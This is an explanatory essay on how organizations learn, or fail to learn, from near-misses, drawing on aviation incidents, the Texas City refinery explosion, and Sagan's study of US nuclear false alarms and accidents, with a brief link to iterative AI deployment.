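# Learning from rare near-misses as a test of iterative AI deployment

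## What is a near-miss, and why can it be read in two ways?

A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because a safeguard, a person or luck prevented it. Airlines, nuclear power plants, chemical works and hospitals collect reports of near-misses, hoping to learn how an accident could happen before one does. These reports matter most where accidents are both rare and severe, since there is little else to learn from. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on a similar approach when they say they can make later systems safe by releasing current ones, watching what goes wrong and fixing it.

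In 2018 a KLM airliner approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport unexpectedly abandoned its landing and climbed away, which put it on a collision course with a Transavia airliner that had just taken off. The air traffic controller noticed, told the KLM crew to turn right immediately and then told the Transavia crew to turn left. Both crews turned, and in the radio transcript that *Safety Listening in High-Risk Situations* reproduces, the Transavia crew report during their turn that they have the other aircraft in sight.

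An airline safety manager could draw two reasonable conclusions from this. One is that the danger is real, because two airliners got onto a collision course beside a busy airport, and perhaps the routes for departures and broken-off landings need another look. The other is that the safeguards work, because the controller saw the problem, both crews obeyed at once and nobody was harmed. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991), a paper on how organizations learn from scarce experience, uses near-collisions between aircraft as an example of this ambiguity. When a pilot avoids a collision, the airline gets evidence both that the threat exists and that it can cope with the threat. The event alone isn't enough to determine which lesson should weigh more.

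The two readings concern different quantities. The expected number of accidents in a year is the number of dangerous situations that arise, multiplied by the chance that every safeguard fails in any one of them. A near-miss is usually bad news about how often dangerous situations arise and mildly good news about the safeguards, since they worked in a real test. Which effect is larger depends on what the organization believed beforehand. A control tower that expected such a conflict once in thirty years and sees two in one summer ought to be alarmed, however well its controllers performed.

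Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, made a related distinction in *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for AIHA, the American association of workplace-health specialists. When people already know roughly how many near-misses go with each accident, a near-miss reminds them of a danger they have measured, and preventing near-misses prevents accidents. When they don't know the ratio, each near-miss that ends harmlessly is evidence about it, and it is rational to take some comfort from that. Ten harmless near-misses are good evidence against a rate of one accident in every two near-misses, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in a thousand.

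This all assumes that a safeguard prevented the harm. If luck prevented it, the comforting reading is much weaker, because the safeguards either were not tested or failed. Definitions differ on whether such cases count as near-misses. In *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*, a near-miss is an incident in which timely detection "or just sheer luck" kept the patient from harm. *Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery* uses a narrower definition: a potentially harmful process that began but that someone or something intercepted before permanent injury. A hospital that uses the narrow definition will record only cases where something worked, so its records will lean towards reassurance. The wider definition is more useful for judging safeguards.

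### Safeguards, precursors, fixes and learning

A safeguard is any device, procedure or person meant to stop a dangerous event from causing harm. At Schiphol it was the controller. Other safeguards in aviation include a device on airliners that warns the crew of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend, and rules on how far apart controllers must keep aircraft.

A precursor is an earlier event that shares part of the causal path of a later or possible accident. Michal Tamuz, who co-wrote the 1991 paper, gives a clear case in *Understanding Accident Precursors* (2004). Analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from American pilots, noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. That distance was too short, but the warning did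 not reach the right people at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, which took no corrective action until wake turbulence had caused several accidents.

Such warnings are easier to recognize afterwards. The sociologist Barry Turner studied 85 disasters and found that unheeded warnings had preceded every one. That does not mean a manager could have picked them out at the time, and Tamuz adds that even after an accident, investigators may struggle to tell whether the conditions before it were precursors or coincidences.

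An organization can also miss a precursor because of how it classifies events. Tamuz describes a near-miss over La Guardia Airport in New York that went unreported because the controllers' rulebook defined "operational error" too narrowly to include it. When two aircraft came closer together than the rules allowed, the label might be "operational error" or "pilot deviation", depending on who was held accountable. Events with different labels went into separate databases, which made it harder to look for shared causes.

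A local fix blocks the specific way one event happened but leaves the wider weakness in place. In one of Tamuz's studies, hospital pharmacists caught faulty prescriptions, rang the junior doctors who had written them and got them corrected. They kept careful records of the errors they had prevented. But the pharmacy gave no feedback to the junior doctors as a group or to the people who trained them, so each call protected one patient without making the next doctor less likely to make the same mistake.

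Organizational learning is a lasting change in what an organization believes and does, caused by experience and kept when staff change. For example, pilots' reports showed, among other things, that even drinking coffee in the cockpit could be a lethal distraction, which led to a regulation requiring a "sterile cockpit", in which crews do only the work of flying at critical moments. A pilot who joined an airline twenty years later and never heard of those reports still follows the rule. Unlike a fix to one part, learning changes what the organization expects, and therefore how it acts when the next event looks a little different from the last. ESReDA's European guidelines, *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), divide the process into reporting, analysis, planning corrective actions, carrying them out and monitoring whether they worked, and treat learning as ineffective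 unless an organization completes every step.

A site can respond to near-misses without learning from them. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured nearly 200. Operators had overfilled a column, petrol escaped from the top of a tower, and the vapour cloud met an ignition source. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, reports in Risk&Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010) that the same tower had released vapour clouds at or near ground level six times in the previous ten years. Operators shut the unit down in two of those cases, and fire crews were called out in four. Any of the six clouds could have exploded if an ignition source had been nearby, so luck played a large part in the outcome.

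BP investigated all six incidents without questioning the design or operating practices that kept producing the clouds. After the explosion, investigators had to piece the story together from scattered sources because the refinery had no account readily available. Hopkins names two measures that would have addressed the underlying weakness: automatic cut-outs on the column, or a flare to burn off escaping material at the point of release. Both cost money, and the site, which was under heavy pressure to cut spending, installed neither.

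### Learning when accidents are rare

Most organizations improve by trial and error. *Why (we think) facilitation works*, a paper on improving health care, describes this as a cycle of variation, selection and retention, in which people try different ways of working, see which gives better results and keep it. The cycle needs errors that the organization can survive and that happen often enough to study. Tamuz points out that accidents in high-hazard industries are too rare to yield much data and too harmful to accept as a way to learn. In medicine, by contrast, preventable deaths are far more numerous and come one patient at a time, usually without press attention.

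The better the aviation industry gets at preventing accidents, the fewer accidents it has to learn from. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) states, "Learning only from rare events means that learning only occurs rarely." Near-misses matter because they are more common than accidents and do far less harm.

March and colleagues described several ways to learn despite the shortage of events. AHRQ PSNet's *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (2008), a US government summary, groups them into experiencing an event more richly and simulating experience. Experiencing an event more richly means studying it as a detailed story rather than as a single data point. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends collecting interpretations from people with different expertise and backgrounds. At Schiphol, the controller, the two crews and the designer of the airport's flight paths would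 each have noticed different things, and together they might reveal weaknesses that played no part that day. But interviews about one near-collision, however many, cannot show how often such events happen.

Treating near-events as data gives analysts something closer to a frequency. After an accident, analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System routinely search their database for near-accidents under similar conditions. The method assumes that only chance separates a near-accident from an accident, an old engineering idea that Tamuz traces to a 1931 book on industrial accidents by H. W. Heinrich. The assumption is sometimes right. On six occasions at the Texas City refinery, only an ignition source was missing. But it can also mislead badly, as the same refinery shows. BP's managers judged safety by injury statistics, and most injuries came from slips, trips and falls, whose causes have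 nothing to do with vapour clouds. Hopkins argues that the low injury rate would have given the chief executive an unwarranted sense of confidence. An organization can therefore learn about a large event by counting small ones only if they share a causal path, and somebody has to establish that they do.

The remaining method is to simulate what did not happen. An investigator changes one fact of the event, keeps the rest, and works out what would have followed. For example, the investigator might suppose that the controller was dealing with another aircraft, or that cloud hid the KLM airliner from the Transavia crew. This method can examine accidents that have never occurred, which counting past events cannot do. But its answers can be no better than the investigator's understanding of the system, and a near-miss often shows that this understanding was wrong.

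March and colleagues warned that such methods do not guarantee valid knowledge, better performance or even the organization's survival. They also wrote that agreeing on what an event meant and interpreting it correctly are conflicting aims, and an organization can quickly agree on a wrong interpretation.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

How far these methods can take an organization depends partly on the technology, and researchers split into two camps. The pessimistic camp follows normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed from his analysis of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to the theory, complex, tightly coupled systems will sometimes fail disastrously whatever their managers do. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways nobody planned or foresaw, and tightly coupled if a failure in one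 part spreads to others before anyone can isolate it. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow describes a dam as tightly coupled and a university as complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. By Perrow's account, which the sociologist John Downer retells in Risk&Regulation, the trouble at Three Mile Island began when moisture leaking from a blocked water filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cold water into the cooling system. The backup valves were inexplicably closed too, though each failure was trivial alone. Perrow calls such accidents normal because of the kind of system that produces them, not because they are frequent. Safeguards do not remove the problem, because they add parts that can interact. Princeton University Press's summary of *Normal Accidents* gives the example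 of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown.

High reliability theory is the view that well-designed and well-run organizations can operate hazardous technology almost without serious accidents. Karlene Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the research began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, where she worked with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin. Karl Weick of the University of Texas soon joined them. They studied organizations that ran dangerous operations with remarkably few disasters and asked what these did differently. The answers included constant training, a culture in which staff at every level put safety first, and overlapping safeguards, so that one person or device catches what another misses. On this view, other organizations can identify and copy those features. A high reliability theorist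 would see a trained controller and two disciplined crews at Schiphol doing what such organizations do every day, while Perrow would be more interested in how the two aircraft got into that situation.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues think the quarrel is partly confused. They complain that the two schools "have talked around each other", in part because neither separates reliability from safety. Reliability means consistently doing what the design or the rules require, and safety means not causing harm. In July 2002, for example, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, although both crews followed their training. The controller and the automatic collision-avoidance device gave conflicting orders. The Russian crew had learned in training to put the controller first and the DHL crew to put the device first, so both aircraft descended. The distinction also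 matters for the comforting reading of a near-miss, because a safeguard that worked reliably may have been the right one only for that event.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the record of American nuclear weapons and found that the organizations in charge often took near-misses as proof that their safeguards worked. The same problem arises with iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps and using what people observe in use to make the current and next systems safer. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, present it as a way to make later systems safe. It is a form of trial and error, so it needs errors that people can survive and study. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for AI deployments to treat near-misses as "data about the health of the deployment stack",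 meaning the model together with the software and people around it, and to turn them into new tests and rules. It is an open question whether a near-miss in use changes what developers expect of their next system, or whether a run of harmless incidents and quick repairs mostly persuades them that their safeguards are working.

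## What did the nuclear organizations do with their near-misses?

By the early 1990s the United States had kept nuclear weapons for nearly half a century without an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war. Many scholars and officials took that record as a sign that the weapons were managed safely. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan searched formerly classified archives for near-misses and for what the organizations in charge did afterwards.

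The two accident theories make different predictions. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists what high reliability theorists expect of a safe organization: it trains its people, has overlapping safeguards, lets the people closest to a danger act on it, and learns from accidents and near-misses. If this holds for nuclear weapons, each scare should improve the system, and scares of the same kind should become rarer. Normal accident theorists expect extra safeguards to fail together or cause new trouble. They also expect commanders to trade some safety for readiness to fight, and people whose careers and budgets depend on the lesson drawn from a near-miss to choose the lesson that suits them.

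Sagan picked nuclear weapons because they ought to favour high reliability theory, the more optimistic view. An accident could kill millions, so leaders had every reason to care, and the armed forces had money, discipline and control over how their people trained and lived. Serious safety problems under those conditions would count more heavily against the theory than problems at a neglected chemical plant. The case is not entirely one-sided, though, because Perrow puts nuclear weapons and early-warning systems among the most complex and tightly coupled technologies, which are the ones his theory expects to have accidents.

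Because no accidental war had happened, Sagan had to use near-misses to compare the theories. According to Robertson's review of *The Limits of Safety*, the main tests were the American response to the Cuban missile crisis, the later early-warning organization and the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland. Sagan used later events, such as a 1973 nuclear alert, to check whether anyone had learned from the earlier ones.

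### Cuba, 1962

On 25 October 1962, three days after President Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error caused the alarm to sound the klaxon that ordered nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots knew there were no drills at that alert level, so they believed war had begun. A car raced out from the command centre and signalled the aircraft to stop as they started down the runway, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, whose list of mishaps follows Sagan where accounts differ.

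Elsewhere, crews bent the safety rules to get weapons ready. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana was rushing its first Minuteman missiles into service and had no armed guards to spare for moving the launch codes and equipment from separate storage, so staff put everything in the silo, where one person could have launched a missile. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, crews fitted nuclear warheads to all but one of the test missiles. At 4 a.m. on 26 October, they launched the unarmed one on its test flight without further orders from Washington. Soviet observers could not have known it was a test. The next day an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia, and fighters with nuclear-armed missiles took off from Alaska to bring it home. Kennedy remarked that there was "always some SOB who doesn't get the word". The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that publishes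 declassified records, describes 27 October as a cascade of human errors that nearly started a world war by accident.

The warning system was improvised as well. Time's *The Buildup for Cuba* reported after the crisis that the Air Force had turned three long-range radars, designed to track satellites, towards Cuba. On 28 October operators at one of them, in Moorestown, New Jersey, told the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attack, that a missile would hit Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa* explains that a simulation tape was playing just as a satellite appeared on the instruments. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation adds that the unit that normally told the radar crew about satellite passes had other work during the crisis, and that the overlapping radars that might have contradicted Moorestown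 were not operating. The warning was recognized as false largely because 9:02 passed without an explosion.

Each of these failures had an obvious fix, such as rewiring the alarm or keeping tapes away from a live radar. But outsiders knew almost nothing about the false warnings for many years, which limited who could learn from them. In October 1973, during a nuclear alert over the war in the Middle East, mechanics repairing a klaxon at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan accidentally set off the base-wide alarm. B-52 crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines before the duty officer recalled them. The fault was new, but a false alarm had again started preparations for war when the crews had good reason to believe it.

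### Thule, 1968

On 21 January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs was flying near Thule, an American air base in north-west Greenland whose radar would give the first warning of Soviet missiles crossing the Arctic. The flight was a safeguard. If the base stopped responding, commanders would need to know whether a missile had destroyed it or a cable had failed. To find out, they had direct communications with the base, a "bomb alarm" that would signal a nuclear explosion, and the bomber's crew, who could report by radio.

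Cushions that a crew member had stowed near a heating vent caught fire, and smoke filled the cabin. The crew bailed out, and one of them died. The abandoned bomber flew over the base and crashed on the sea ice about seven miles away. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

The cushions explain the fire, but Sagan was more interested in what commanders would have seen if the crash had caused a nuclear explosion near the base. The bomb alarm would have signalled an attack, and both the base and the bomber would have gone silent. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards that people had counted as independent. *Limits of safety* (1995), a conference abstract, makes the general claim that adding safety devices to complex organizations often creates hidden failures of this kind.

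The crash and the bomber's mission are documented, but the idea that the accident could have been mistaken for an attack is Sagan's inference. That mistake would have required a nuclear explosion, and according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, designers could not then guarantee that a detonation of the conventional explosives would never cause one. Commanders would also have had to act on the silence from Thule before anyone reached the base by another route. This was a possible path to war, but nobody has a good estimate of its probability.

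The Pentagon had an earlier warning in January 1966, when a B-52 on a similar patrol collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, and four hydrogen bombs fell out. Officials then cut the number of patrols but kept some flying, including the one that watched Thule. They stopped carrying nuclear weapons on these alert flights only after the second crash. Removing the weapons was better than adding another safeguard, because a bomber with no nuclear weapons aboard cannot drop or burn them. Leveson and colleagues argue that eliminating a hazard is usually more effective and cheaper than adding redundancy.

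### Test data, 1979

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The system automatically sent the false warning to other command posts, including the Pentagon and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. NORAD judged that there was no attack eight minutes after the first test data appeared, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

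Defense Secretary Harold Brown then explained the alarm to President Carter in a top-secret memorandum, which survives with its covering notes in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). By Brown's account, NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but officers noticed within about a minute that the satellites and radars, which also fed the command posts directly, showed nothing. He wrote that the final judgement took less than six minutes.

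Brown took the near-miss as evidence both that something needed fixing and that the system as a whole was reliable. He wrote that the incident "causes me real concern and requires corrective actions". But he treated the reliability of the whole system as the "higher order of concern", and he found "considerable reassurance" there because the redundant warning paths had worked and people at every level had shown good judgement. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, passed this on to Carter, summarizing it as the system having been "vindicated".

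Some of that reassurance was justified. The direct feeds from the satellites and radars did not depend on the faulty display, and they contradicted it quickly. Brown had less justification for writing that NORAD had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning to all concerned.

Four months later, test data got into the live system twice in two days. On 5 March 1980, during tests of a new radar site on the west coast, the computer mistook one simulated target for a real one. On 6 March, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that the staff had notified everyone involved in the second test 72 hours ahead, so they recognized the error at once and no forces reacted. Brown's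 rule had therefore made a repeat less dangerous but had not prevented it. William Perry, the Pentagon official responsible for research and engineering, gave Brown the "good news" that the test procedures ruled out a false alert. He also immediately sent an assistant secretary to NORAD to look for further corrections.

Nobody established exactly how the November alarm had happened. On 14 March 1980 Hartinger (1980), the general commanding NORAD, wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that four months of investigation had not reproduced the failure. He wrote that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both, but that "stringent safeguards have been established to preclude a repetition". He could reasonably have claimed that the safeguards blocked the most likely paths to another false alarm, but without a known cause he could not rule out others, and events the week before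 had already shown that test data could get through.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD briefers told Senator Gary Hart in December 1979 that they had already asked for one of the wider repairs, a separate computer for testing, but that their superiors had refused for "lack of funds". After the alarms, the money was found and NORAD got a test centre away from Cheyenne Mountain. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, put the centre's cost at $16 million in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). It judged the November failure preventable.

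The 1979 false alarm resembled the confusion at Moorestown seventeen years earlier. In both, a simulation ran on or beside equipment that other people were using to watch for a real attack, and the simulated missiles were reported to commanders as real. But the two events differed in ways that matter for what NORAD could have learned. At Moorestown, a few operators mixed up a tape with a satellite and reported one missile by voice. In 1979, computers automatically sent warnings of a mass attack to several headquarters, but those headquarters had working independent sensors. A rule keeping simulations off live equipment would have helped in both cases. The event of 5 March 1980 was even more like Moorestown, since staff were testing a radar and one simulated target was taken as real. These similarities give some support to Sagan's general point about memory, but they cannot prove that NORAD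 had forgotten 1962. The command may have remembered and decided that separate equipment cost too much.

### A 46-cent chip, 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. SAC called NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. The missiles disappeared from SAC's display, which later showed land-based missiles instead. Then the Pentagon's screens showed an attack too. Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and displays at different posts showed different attacks. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed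 there was no threat.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, traced the fault to an integrated circuit, which the press later priced at 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were open. Each message had the form of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the circuit replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending. On 6 June they ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault. This reproduced the alarm, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

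Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", since people had correctly judged the false data, and denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. GAO's auditors thought that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 their chief told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators also raised a danger that official reassurances usually left out. Officers had recognized false data when nothing else was happening, but they might not have been able to deal with a real attack that arrived just after a stream of false warnings.

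In 1980 NORAD did more than replace a chip. Engineers stopped using a blank attack warning to test the lines, so a corrupted test message could no longer look like an attack. They added programs to check that outgoing messages matched the incoming data, and gave NORAD's staff a display of what they were transmitting. SAC's controller, who had been instructed to alert the bombers on any sign of attack, under most conditions now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds first. These changes protected against other faults of the same type, which replacing the chip alone would not have done. NORAD also launched no interceptors in June, which the National Security Archive takes as a sign that the command had learned something from November.

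Brown's expectations changed too. In November he had told Carter that it could not happen again. In July 1980 he warned that "another, unrelated malfunction may someday generate another false alert". He also reported that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again, and Carter pencilled an exclamation mark beside this. Brown still trusted human judgement as the last safeguard.

The older weaknesses took much longer to fix. In 1978 GAO had recommended replacing NORAD's computers, which the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force had chosen for standardization and which could not meet NORAD's needs. GAO also blamed years of delay on management split among many contractors and offices. NORAD consolidated the contracts, but the Pentagon's promised date for new computers slipped from 1987 to 1992 at the earliest. In his testimony *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, GAO head Bowsher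 (1985) credited NORAD with addressing the causes of the 1979 and 1980 alarms but added that "false events have not stopped". In 1991 GAO found that a complete system would cost at least $360 million more than the Air Force had reported to Congress, and that some requirements had been put off.

### Why the lessons stayed narrow

Sagan argues that people in these organizations had reasons to learn less from the events than they could have. When an investigation can end careers or shrink a budget, blaming an operator or a component is safer than blaming the design that senior people approved. The 1995 abstract calls these "parochial interests" and lists them as a limit on learning from both accidents and near-accidents.

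The public explanations for the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 blamed one person, then one part. The Pentagon first told the press that a NORAD employee had loaded the wrong tape in 1979. In fact, test software had entered the live display in a way that no investigator could reproduce. The June 1980 alarms were publicly attributed to a 46-cent chip. The chip did cause them, but GAO's auditors stressed the insufficient checks on outgoing messages, because without those checks any similar component could have done the same.

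Officials also had to defend the organization in their reports on the alarms. Brown's November memorandum recorded the lessons and ended with points to stress if Congress, the press or allies asked questions. The State Department told NATO allies that NORAD had launched its interceptors because of an earlier alert, but Sagan pointed out that there had been no such alert. At the time the United States was trying to persuade the allies to accept new nuclear missiles in Europe, and officials worried that the Soviet Union would cast doubt on American control of the weapons.

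Officials may also have misled reporters about the November alarm, though this is harder to prove. They told reporters that nobody senior had needed to be informed. But Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, recalled Brzezinski telling him about a night-time call that reported an all-out Soviet attack, and that the correction came a minute before Brzezinski meant to ring the president. The National Security Archive connects this call with the November alarm and infers that officials misled reporters. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, dates the call to June 1980. If he is right, the charge loses its main support.

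Secrecy kept the lessons from people who could have used them. Historians learned of a third false alert, on 28 May 1980, six days before the famous one, only from a declassified memorandum. Only the operators knew about this precursor, which was listed in NORAD's own chronology. Secrecy also limited criticism inside the government. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, wrote in November 1979 that such alerts were not rare and that officials had a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". It isn't clear that his memorandum reached the Secretary of State.

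Finally, officials credited the safeguards for the good outcomes, as people also did in experiments on how they judge near-misses. Brown did this in November, a White House aide the following March, and the senators in October 1980. The aide was writing about a Soviet training launch that had briefly seemed to threaten Oregon. In a memorandum that the National Security Archive has published, he wrote that the procedures had "worked well".

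Sagan has strong evidence for the events, the refused test computer, the errors in the official accounts and the repetitions. The claim that self-protection caused the poor learning is an inference. Money and engineering difficulty would also explain some of the delays, and Brown was candid with Carter about the faults. Brown probably believed his own reassurance, since he gave it in a secret memorandum as well as in public. Sincere belief is worse than dishonesty for the theory that organizations learn from near-misses, because people who think the system has proved itself have no reason to look further.

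### The reply from high reliability theorists

Defenders of the organizations can point out that officials ended the nuclear-armed patrols, built the test centre and redesigned the warning messages. Of the thousands of conferences to evaluate warning signals during the eighteen months of alarms in 1979 and 1980, four went as far as a threat assessment. NORAD never called a missile attack conference, the next stage, which would have brought in the president. Defenders can also point out that no accidental nuclear war has occurred, although how much a clean record can prove about a rare catastrophe is a statistical question that needs its own treatment.

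Todd La Porte, one of the founders of high reliability research, objected in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* in 1994 that Sagan had turned a set of observations into a rival theory. He said the Berkeley group had described what its successful organizations had in common, but had not claimed that any organization with those features would be free of accidents, or that nuclear commands had them. Perrow, writing in the same journal, thought Sagan had brought accident theory "much closer to maturity". Sagan replied that the Berkeley group had paid too little attention to power and interests inside organizations.

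La Porte's correction is fair, but it makes his side's position harder to test. If the theory only describes organizations that have already succeeded, no failure can count against it, because any organization that fails is excluded. Such a theory gives little help to an outsider who must decide in advance whether to trust an organization.

### Can near-misses tell the theories apart?

Leveson and colleagues make the objection from a neutral position. They call Sagan's collection of near-misses masterful and observe that a reader could take it as a story of "how lucky we are" or of how well defended the system is. They find Perrow's theory no easier to test. He places nuclear weapons in his most dangerous category, yet there has been no accidental nuclear detonation, and he admitted that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled some industries were partly from how often they had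 accidents. A classification made that way would fit any accident record.

The objection holds for the largest question, because no list of near-misses can settle whether a catastrophe will eventually happen. But the theories also differ on smaller points that leave evidence.

Three of the four episodes support Perrow's view that safeguards can cause trouble. The bomber that crashed near Thule was there to confirm warnings. The November 1979 alarm came from testing, which is meant to make a system reliable. The false numbers of 3 June 1980 were in messages sent only to show that the lines were open, and the alarm of 6 June came from the search for the fault. High reliability theory is consistent with this pattern but does not readily explain it.

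It also matters whether the remaining safeguards were independent. At Moorestown they mostly weren't, and commanders had to wait until the predicted explosion didn't happen. In 1979 and 1980 the satellites and radars reported separately from NORAD's computers and exposed the errors in about a minute. This supports high reliability theory, since redundancy worked as its designers had promised. But it supports the theory only for calm conditions, because nobody has had to make the same judgement with Soviet missiles in flight for some other reason. Sagan argued that officers might have sent the bombers up, or done something worse, if there had been a test launch at the wrong moment or a serious quarrel with Moscow. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a call in which William Odom, Brzezinski's military aide, said that a false report of a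 missile off Oregon had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

The clearest test of whether the organizations learned would be whether events of the same type became less frequent. But Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 NORAD had kept no record of occasions when its computers or communications equipment produced false data. Its spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year. NORAD did count the conferences held to evaluate possible threats, 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, but those depended mostly on what the satellites and radars picked up, including Soviet launches, so they cannot measure NORAD's own mistakes. Without a count that starts before the repairs, nobody can say whether the repairs reduced the errors. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a historian of nuclear command, wrote that failures continued after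 1980 but did not lead to alerts. If that is right, the organizations had become better at catching errors.

If the organizations learned directly from near-misses, reforms should have begun inside them soon after each event. Some did, such as the new message format. The test centre took outside pressure. Before the alarm, NORAD's engineers had already seen the problem, but their superiors refused to fund the centre. After the alarms reached the newspapers and Congress, the Pentagon approved it in under two months, instead of the usual twelve to eighteen. Publicity therefore helped turn the engineers' knowledge into a change. Neither theory predicts this exactly, but Sagan's emphasis on interests explains it better than a safety culture does.

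On this evidence, normal accident theory better explains how near-misses begin and why lessons spread so slowly, while high reliability theory better explains why the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended so quickly.

### Weapons accidents and luck

Later research has extended the record from warning systems to the weapons themselves. In September 1980 a Titan II missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and threw its nine-megaton warhead several hundred feet into the air. The journalist Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* centers on this accident, and The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety* gives his main argument, that the United States often relied on an illusion of safety. The Pentagon lists 32 serious nuclear weapons accidents, but Drollette's *Introduction* (2023) to an issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on close calls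 cites Schlosser's estimate that the real number is probably in the hundreds. The numbers differ partly because the Pentagon files some similar accidents under other names, much as the La Guardia near-miss disappeared because of a rulebook.

In his review of Schlosser's book in The American Scholar, Sagan pointed to engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, as a group that did learn. They spent years pressing for new safety systems and eventually persuaded senior Pentagon officials to add them to the arsenal. Air Force officers and civilians often opposed the changes, fearing a loss of readiness. After the Damascus explosion, the Secretary of the Air Force still called the Titan "a perfectly safe system to operate".

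The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argued in 2017 that scholars and officials had left luck out of their accounts of nuclear crises and so overestimated how far anyone controlled them. Any good outcome can be put down to luck afterwards, so a checkable definition is more useful. An outcome can be called lucky if no safeguard designed for the purpose stopped the event. By that standard the outcome of the November 1979 alarm was not luck, because officers compared the display with independent sensors, as their procedures required. The outcome at Volk Field was closer to luck, since no procedure is known to have relied on someone driving a car after the aircraft. At Thule the design of the bombs may have prevented a nuclear explosion, but nobody chose where the empty bomber crashed.

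## Why do people and organizations read a near-miss as a success?

Harold Brown took comfort from an alarm that ended well. People in experiments have reacted in much the same way, even though they had no budget to defend or allies to reassure. Blame and secrecy, which Sagan emphasized, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The best-known of these experiments come from two researchers at Georgetown University's business school. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional project manager. In the version of the case they later described in Harvard Business Review, the manager was launching an unmanned spacecraft and, short of time, skipped both a peer review and the investigation of a possible design flaw. Everyone read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings.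 In the first, the mission succeeded. In the second, the flaw caused trouble after launch, and the spacecraft could still send back its data only because the sun happened to be in a helpful position. In the third, the same trouble occurred with the sun in the wrong position, and the mission failed.

Participants gave the manager similar ratings for the near-miss and the success, and significantly worse ones for the failure. This makes little sense as a judgement of his decisions, because the near-miss and the failure came from the same shortcuts and the same flaw, and differed only in the position of the sun. People who read about the near-miss also had reason to think less of him than people who read about the success, because they knew the flaw was real and the others did not. NASA's own staff made the same judgement as the students. In a separate experiment, pilots judged the events behind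 a close call much as they judged those behind a good outcome.

Dillon and Tinsley then had students make the decisions themselves, running a simulated Mars rover day by day for payoffs. The students could look up estimates of wheel damage. All of them saw data on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near-misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option.

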